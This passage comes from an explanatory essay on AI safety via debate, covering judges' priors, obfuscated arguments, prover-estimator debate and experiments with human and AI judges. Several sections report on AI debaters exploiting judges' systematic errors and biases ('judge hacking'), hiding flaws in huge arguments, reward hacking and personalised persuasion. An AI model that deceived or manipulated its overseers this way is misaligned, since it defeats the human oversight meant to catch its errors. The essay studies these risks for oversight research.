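The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge checks the last step without error. Irving and colleagues call the proof an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve all of PSPACE. If the skeptic thought a check gave the wrong result one time in 1,000, a result in favor of catastrophe would raise his probability of catastrophe only to about 55%. His prior would therefore matter again, unless the rules required him to report the check's result instead of his own opinion.

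### Debates in which the judge has to weigh the evidence

A judge could not decide a debate about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 from a single step. The systems could settle many factual points, but the judge would still have to weigh them together. Suppose the whole transcript has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favor of catastrophe, and the judge rules for whichever answer then seems more likely.

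| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptic | 0.12% | 3.5% | No catastrophe |
| Concerned researcher | 20% | 88% | Catastrophe |

Both judges understood the debate and interpreted it the same way, but they named different winners. The skeptic would rule for catastrophe only if the ratio were above 832, while the researcher would do so if it were above 4.

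This would distort training. If the skeptic is the judge and the strongest available evidence has a ratio of 30, both systems do best by answering "no catastrophe" from the start. That is fine if his prior is accurate, but otherwise training rewards his mistake, and an honest opponent can't win by disputing it.

Irving and colleagues raise a related worry that a system might open with a falsehood the judge already believes. They cite research on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than whether it is valid. The skeptic in the table shows no such bias, since he gave the evidence its full weight. If he had shown belief bias by discounting the evidence to a ratio of 3 because he disliked the conclusion, his ruling would have been the same.

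Better instructions, practice, and choosing judges who do well on tests of reasoning might reduce belief bias, but they would not change an honest prior. Irving and colleagues also suggest a majority vote. If judges make random mistakes 20% of the time, a majority of 11 independent judges will be wrong only about 1% of the time. But a vote would not help in this debate, because 11 judges who all start with a prior of 0.12% would all rule against catastrophe.

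It might help to ask judges how strong the evidence was instead of who won. The skeptic and the researcher would then both answer 30, and the systems could earn points for changing that number. Irving and colleagues consider graded scores from judges for a different reason. A losing system risks little by trying a misleading argument, and a graded score could penalize it for that.

Judges would still have to combine many pieces of evidence into one number. One system could summarize the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues think this works perfectly if the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition. The logarithms of likelihood ratios can be added, but only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Five studies with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 32 if they are independent, but only 2 if they all analyze the same data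 in the same way. The total could therefore be badly wrong even if every study were sound, and the opponent would have no single faulty study to point to. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate and similar methods have no good solution to this problem.

### Arguments too large for anyone to find the flaw

Even when a question does come down to checkable steps, an honest system may be unable to find the faulty one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest system could claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest system knows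 that this is false for at least one range but can't tell which, so it has to guess, and guess again each time the dishonest system divides the chosen range. If it guesses wrong even once, it ends up attacking a true claim and loses the debate.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It can affect any argument with enough parts to make a mistake hard to find. It arose unprompted in earlier experiments on debate. Zeno's arguments against motion pose a similar problem for people.

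One solution is to make the systems write out their whole argument in a form that people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the system arguing for the correct answer then does better on average, even with limited computing power. But for a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every line works.

Prover-estimator debate avoids writing everything out by giving the two systems different jobs:

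1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely the claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats.
5. In the last round, a human judges a simple claim, and the answer shows whether the prover was right about the estimator's error.

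The prover gains points when it correctly predicts the direction of an error, and it gains more for larger errors. In the rounds before the human is involved, it gains points by predicting how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with its old ones.

Suppose exactly one of the prover's ten claims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator can assign each claim a 90% probability of being true and still be certain that one of the ten is false. It can therefore reject the conclusion without finding the flaw. The prover can't exploit this, because the claim it picks will probably be true, and 90% is only 10 points too low for a true claim. If the prover hides a flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

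Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, hold its own against a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computing power. An honest prover can win too, but only if it knows the answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part is wrong

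A lower ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the prover claims that most studies did. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most 20%. In an argument with 20 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 20, and if each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong could be as high as 100%.

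A true answer that has only unstable arguments will therefore lose. Some of the 2023 skeptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments, would approve of this result. Developers could at least detect the problem, because the prover's average score would stay below a known threshold.

Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed an error in the original proof's definition of stability. The estimator's computing needs also grow very quickly with the number of claims per round. The main factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten, so the ten claims in the example would be too many.

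The method also treats the human's answer in the last round as the truth, so although it can stop a prover from hiding a flaw in a huge argument, it can't correct a judge whose priors lead to wrong answers about simple claims.

### Training finds the judge's weak spots

Geoffrey Irving has since tried to relax the assumption that the judge is always right. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), he assumes that human judges' answers may be randomly or systematically wrong, and argues that the whole procedure has to be safe anyway. Asking judges more often reduces random error but not systematic error. Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone would decide what error rate to plan for.

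Even a low rate of systematic error can be dangerous, because training rewards a system for finding the errors. Suppose a judge is wrong about one in every thousand gates of the million-gate calculation. A false step at a random gate would fool the judge only 0.1% of the time, but a system that has learned which gates the judge gets wrong could put its false step at one of them every time, as long as the answer depends on that gate.

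This happened in a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, where the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest system and a lying one took turns choosing them. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely across the digits, but the errors that remained under debate were concentrated where it was easiest to fool. Most involved 8s and 9s, such as a 5 passed off as an 8.

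Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pattern if AI systems take over safety research, with the systems making mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for AI systems exploiting people's prior beliefs and biases. An honest opponent can try to expose this, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that doing so helps only if the judge recognizes the flaw.

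A debate could be unsafe even if the judge ruled correctly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a system could debate honestly and still reveal information in the transcript that it should have kept private.

### What would it take for people and AI systems to agree?

A debate needs only a correct ruling, not agreement. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) examines how much communication it would take for people and AI systems to agree about what they are trying to achieve. It considers N participants, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives each of D possible situations a score between 0 and 1. The participants exchange messages until, for every objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, with a high enough probability.

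Aaronson's limit on the length of a conversation applied to people who share a prior, but Nayebi lets the participants start with different ones. They are otherwise ideal. They reason perfectly, cooperate, and know what kinds of information the others have. Even so, in the hardest cases they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, as does narrowing the margin from 10 points to one. Doubling the number of participants quadruples it. The minimum is small for a short list of objectives. But if every situation needed its own objective and took 100 yes-or-no features to describe, there would be about 10^30 objectives.

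This rules out any method that efficiently guarantees agreement about all human values, however intelligent the participants are, but agreement may still be possible on a short list of values, or on a long list that happens to be easy. Nayebi recommends finding a small set of values that most people can accept.

Different priors can make agreement much more expensive. Nayebi considers a broad class of methods in which the participants first work out a common prior and no single bit counts as overwhelming evidence. The minimum is then proportional to

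M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε))

where ν is the distance between the priors. As the priors get closer, the term containing D disappears. The number of possible situations therefore adds to this minimum only when the participants start from different priors. With 10^30 situations, even a tiny difference would be enough to make agreement impractical.

Rare events are a further problem for participants with limited computing power, who have to estimate one another's opinions by sampling possible situations. If their priors differ only about a one-in-a-million event, they may need about a million samples before sending their first message. Nayebi concludes that in a large enough world some reward hacking is inevitable, meaning that an AI system will find situations where it can score well without doing what people wanted. Nayebi recommends concentrating supervision on the most dangerous situations.

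Nayebi also describes a method meant to guarantee eventual agreement, but the proof assumes that participants who still disagree will sooner or later surprise each other and learn something. This assumption fails in the six-card game with the trick deck, where Alice and Bob disagree but never surprise each other. The guarantee therefore seems to require that participants have enough private information to keep learning from each other, and the skeptic and the researcher may have little left after eight weeks of argument.

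### Where human disputes are a fair comparison

AI debaters never have to convince each other. If they are copies of one model, they start with much the same information and priors, and each can defend whatever answer it expects to win. The 2023 project is therefore a poor guide to their behavior. A system that switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through the vacation debate would lose, even though changing your mind can be a sign of progress in a conversation between people.

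The comparison fits the judge much better, who is in the same position as an audience member at the Munk debate. Irving and colleagues suggest studying courts, where experts explain technical matters to judges and juries who lack their knowledge. They also suggest asking the judge for an opinion at several points in the debate. If the last statement still swings that opinion, the debate has not worked. But a stable opinion isn't necessarily correct, since the skeptic could settle at 3.5% and the researcher at 88%.

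Developers who supervise AI systems can show the same debate to judges with very different priors, an option that two people in an argument lack. If the skeptic and the researcher give the same ruling, the difference between their priors did not decide it, although both could still be wrong for a reason they share. If they disagree, the developers know that the ruling depends on who the judge is, and they can leave that question out of training.

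## What have experiments shown about AI debates before judges who already hold opinions?

The skeptic and the researcher would rule differently on a debate about AI catastrophe, and nobody could check who was right until 2100. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing questions whose answers they already know and recruiting judges who disagree about the subject. They can then see whether a debate brings judges on both sides closer to the truth.

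### COVID-19 claims before mainstream and skeptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans with opposing views about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Participants from both groups judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers.

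Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after getting help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a debate, two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either. In a *consultancy*, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
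| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and skeptical judges. The figures in the abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical ones, are the differences between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy, where judges hear from a single adviser. The two figures differ mainly because the adviser misled mainstream judges, and the 4.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

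Mainstream judges who started with the right answer gave it up 60% of the time when a wrong adviser contradicted them, while those who started with the wrong answer gave it up 78% of the time when a right adviser contradicted them. Persuading them was therefore weak evidence that the adviser was right, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, compared with about 1.8 for skeptical judges.

The study is a weaker test of opposing priors than it looks because the two groups were right almost equally often before the debates. Their general views about COVID-19 barely predicted how accurately they would judge specific claims. The results by confidence are more informative. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence.

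The comparison with consultancy is also flawed, because the debates had more practiced and probably more careful judges. All the judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring people who had engaged thoughtfully.

### Judges who start with a false belief

The closest thing to a replication is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reports five experiments with 507 people. Each person judged only one session, so practice could not affect the comparison. The topics were ten technologies that most people know little about. Participants first chose between two general statements about, for example, whether supersonic aircraft exist, and then between two narrower ones about, for example, whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

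In the main debate experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

This time, people's general beliefs strongly predicted their answers:

| General belief | People | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 47 | 29 (62%) | 33 (70%) |
| False | 45 | 9 (20%) | 20 (44%) |

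In both groups, about a third of the people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, so the groups seem to have responded to the debates in much the same way. But people with a false general belief started out less accurate, and even after a debate they were right less than half the time. Neither group is large enough for its own gain to be statistically significant.

Combining the judges' answers into votes of three did not solve this problem. The vote's accuracy rose from 67% to 83% where most members held the true general belief, and from 19% to 42% where most held the false one. Letting people discuss a debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63% to 62%.

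AI judges were less predictable. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. Under the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% and GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. These results may reflect role-playing more than priors, because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough. Rahman's team had more success with AI judges that imitated its human participants. These judges were right up to 78.5% of the time after a debate.

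### How these results changed the picture

Most earlier experiments did not measure what judges believed about the subject. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about a text that the judge could not see. Rahman and colleagues report that human judges in that study reached up to 88% accuracy. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when no such information was hidden from AI judges, they did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

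Later work suggests that debate helps when the debaters can tell the judge something the judge doesn't know. That would explain why people gained from debates about unfamiliar technologies while AI judges, whose training data probably covered them, often did not. Debate may also work less well when the debaters are much stronger than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

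These experiments generally favored debate over consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many human judges' mistakes in an earlier study to a lone adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. But debate can easily outperform an adviser who is wrong half the time. A real AI system would usually be right, and its overseers would know that.

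In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was correct most of the time but not always, which gave them a prior about the model instead of the subject. In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong but not more accurate overall. In another study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

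An overseer who always trusted that model would be right 75% of the time, so a debate is useful only if it improves on that. This is difficult because the model gives three right answers for every wrong one. If reading both sides made overseers 15 points better at catching wrong answers but 5 points worse at accepting right ones, their overall accuracy would stay the same.

### Can skill move a judge as well as truth?

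Judges can also respond to how well each side argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Changing one side's rhetorical style shifted verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 points, whether or not it was right. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That difference may partly reflect the stories, since there were only four and the same side always spoke first in each.

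In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on matters of opinion, such as whether students should wear uniforms. They assigned 900 people to argue for or against a proposition in one of 600 short debates. The opponent was either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

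| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent, compared with a human who had no personal information |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81% |
| GPT-4 without it | +22% (not significant) |
| Human with personal information | −16% (not significant) |

When GPT-4 with personal information and a human opponent differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Its advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on the topics people felt most strongly about, but those topics made up only a third of the data, which is too little to show that strong opinions resist this kind of persuasion.

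The trial measured changes of opinion, not accuracy, so it does not show that GPT-4 would beat an honest opponent on a factual question. Its participants also had to defend a position, and in every other condition they tended to move further toward it. A judge, who has no side to defend, might be easier to persuade.

An oversight debate would also differ in that both AI systems could tailor their arguments to the judge. When Rahman and colleagues told both debaters about an AI judge's assigned background and beliefs, the judge was right 78.5% of the time, and 77.3% when the debaters knew nothing about the judge. Two equally well-informed debaters may cancel out each other's advantage, though nobody appears to have tested this with human judges.

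### Does debate among AI models improve on a vote?

Developers also use a different kind of debate, in which several AI models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested groups of five copies of a model on seven sets of questions to find out how much of the benefit comes from the discussion. In the version shown here, each model saw all the others' answers.

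| Average accuracy | One model alone | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting without debate did best on average for both models. Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model that works like drawing marbles from an urn. Suppose each of five AI models has an urn with six marbles for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each model draws a marble, announces that answer and puts the marble back. Each model then adds five marbles to its urn, one matching each announced answer, including its own.

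On average, three of the five announcements will be right. Each urn then has nine right marbles out of 15, which is still 60%. The share rises to 73% if all five are right and falls to 40% if all are wrong, but the average does not change, so each model's belief in the right answer is a martingale.

A vote can still help. If each of the five is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they debate for one round first, this falls to 67.5%, because they pick up the same random mistakes.

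This result is much bleaker than the martingale rule for a rational person. The concerned researcher can't expect a 90% accurate test to raise her probability of catastrophe. But if a catastrophe is coming, the test will on average raise her probability from 20% to about 63%, because it provides information about the world. In the urn model, even belief in the right answer stays the same on average, because the announcements contain no information the models didn't already have.

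The proof depends on some strong assumptions:

- Each model's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the models it listens to, as it does when they all start out alike.
- They give every answer the same weight.
- They respond only to the answers, not to the reasons behind them.

If right answers come with more convincing reasons than wrong ones, the last two assumptions fail and debate can improve accuracy. To estimate how much this could help, Choi and colleagues let models keep a right answer once they had given it, which requires knowing the answers in advance. After five rounds, accuracy on logic questions was 68% instead of 50%. Nudging models toward the majority's answer, which doesn't require knowing the right one, raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below voting without debate.

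Real debates can also do worse than the urn model implies. A single Qwen model answered arithmetic questions correctly 81% of the time, but a vote after five rounds of debate was right only 67% of the time. But debate slightly outperformed voting alone on medical questions when the models had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

*SLMJury* (2026) found that having AI judges vote barely improved accuracy, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. The best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

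In oversight by debate, the debaters bring arguments to a judge instead of updating on each other's answers, so the urn model doesn't describe it. People in both experiments on prior beliefs became more accurate after watching a debate, so they must have learned something from the arguments.

### When should an AI debate stop?

Since extra rounds take computing time and can reduce accuracy, researchers have looked for ways to end a debate once the models' opinions stabilize. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) adapts Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, to measure how divided the models are, and looks for the best stopping threshold. Ordinary Shannon entropy is 0.97 bits for five models split three to two, 0.72 for a four-to-one split, and zero if they all agree. According to the paper, stopping too early can leave opposing arguments unresolved.

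In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), an AI judge scores how closely the models' latest positions align after each round. A sequential test then accumulates this evidence until the likelihood ratio is high or low enough to decide whether the models have reached a consensus. With a 5% risk of each kind of error, the standard version of the test stops at a ratio of about 19 or 1/19. These error rates don't measure whether the consensus is true. According to the paper, the stopping rule saves computing but does not by itself improve an answer.

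Another approach, tested in *Meta-Moderator* (2026), is to train a moderator to decide when to stop the debate and to choose the final answer. On a set of school math problems, the moderator was right 83.8% of the time. Accuracy was 79.4% when it chose only the stopping point and the models voted on the answer, so how the answer is chosen matters as well as the timing.

### Is the question settled, or has the prior won?

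Stable opinions are weak evidence that a question is settled. In the urn model, opinions always stabilize eventually because each round adds five marbles to a growing total. In the first round, a model at 60% can rise by 13 points or fall by 20. If it is still at 60% after 20 rounds, the next round can move it by less than three points. A rule that stops the discussion when opinions stabilize would therefore end it even if the models had learned nothing.

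Agreement can also come from conformity. In one experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 watched a debate and then had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. The group's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, though the discussions would have looked successful if measured by entropy.

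A single human judge's percentage may stay stable for at least three reasons. The debaters may have run out of new evidence, the judge may have stopped listening, or the judge's prior, like the skeptic's, may be so extreme that even strong evidence barely changes the percentage.

### What could a round-by-round log reveal?

Neither of the experiments on prior beliefs asked judges for a probability between rounds of debate. A log of those probabilities could help distinguish the three causes. Suppose the skeptic, a colleague with the same prior and the researcher all judge a three-round debate about AI catastrophe:

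| Judge | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Implied likelihood ratios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptic | 0.12% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5, 3, 2 |
| Skeptic's colleague | 0.12% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 5, 1, 1 |
| Concerned researcher | 20% | 56% | 79% | 88% | 5, 3, 2 |

If developers recorded only the rulings, the skeptic and his colleague would look identical, since both reject catastrophe. From the log, developers can see that the skeptic interpreted every round as the researcher did, so those two differ only in their priors. The colleague found nothing persuasive after round one. He may have stopped listening or spotted a flaw that the others missed, and the developers could ask him which. If they had stopped the debate once his percentage stabilized, they would have ended it after round two and missed the evidence in round three that doubled the other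 two judges' odds.

The log could also be used to identify judges who react too strongly to whoever spoke last. A rational judge's probabilities should follow a martingale, so the sum of the squared changes in each debate should average no more than p(1 − p) over many debates, where p is the starting probability. For a judge who starts at 50%, the limit is 0.25. A judge who went from 50% to 80% and back three times would reach 0.54. That could happen in one unusual debate, but a judge who averaged 0.54 over many debates would be overreacting.

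To test a stopping rule, developers could continue some debates on questions with known answers past the point where the rule would have ended them. If judges often move toward the truth in the extra rounds, the rule stops debates too early. Developers could also check whether judges who report 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In the COVID-19 study, judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debate and worse after consultancy.

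Asking judges for a number after every round could change how they judge, perhaps by making them reluctant to contradict their earlier answers. Developers could test this by asking some judges only at the end. They should also hide the log of these answers from the debaters during training, since a system that could see each judge's reaction to every argument could learn which weak arguments persuade which judges.
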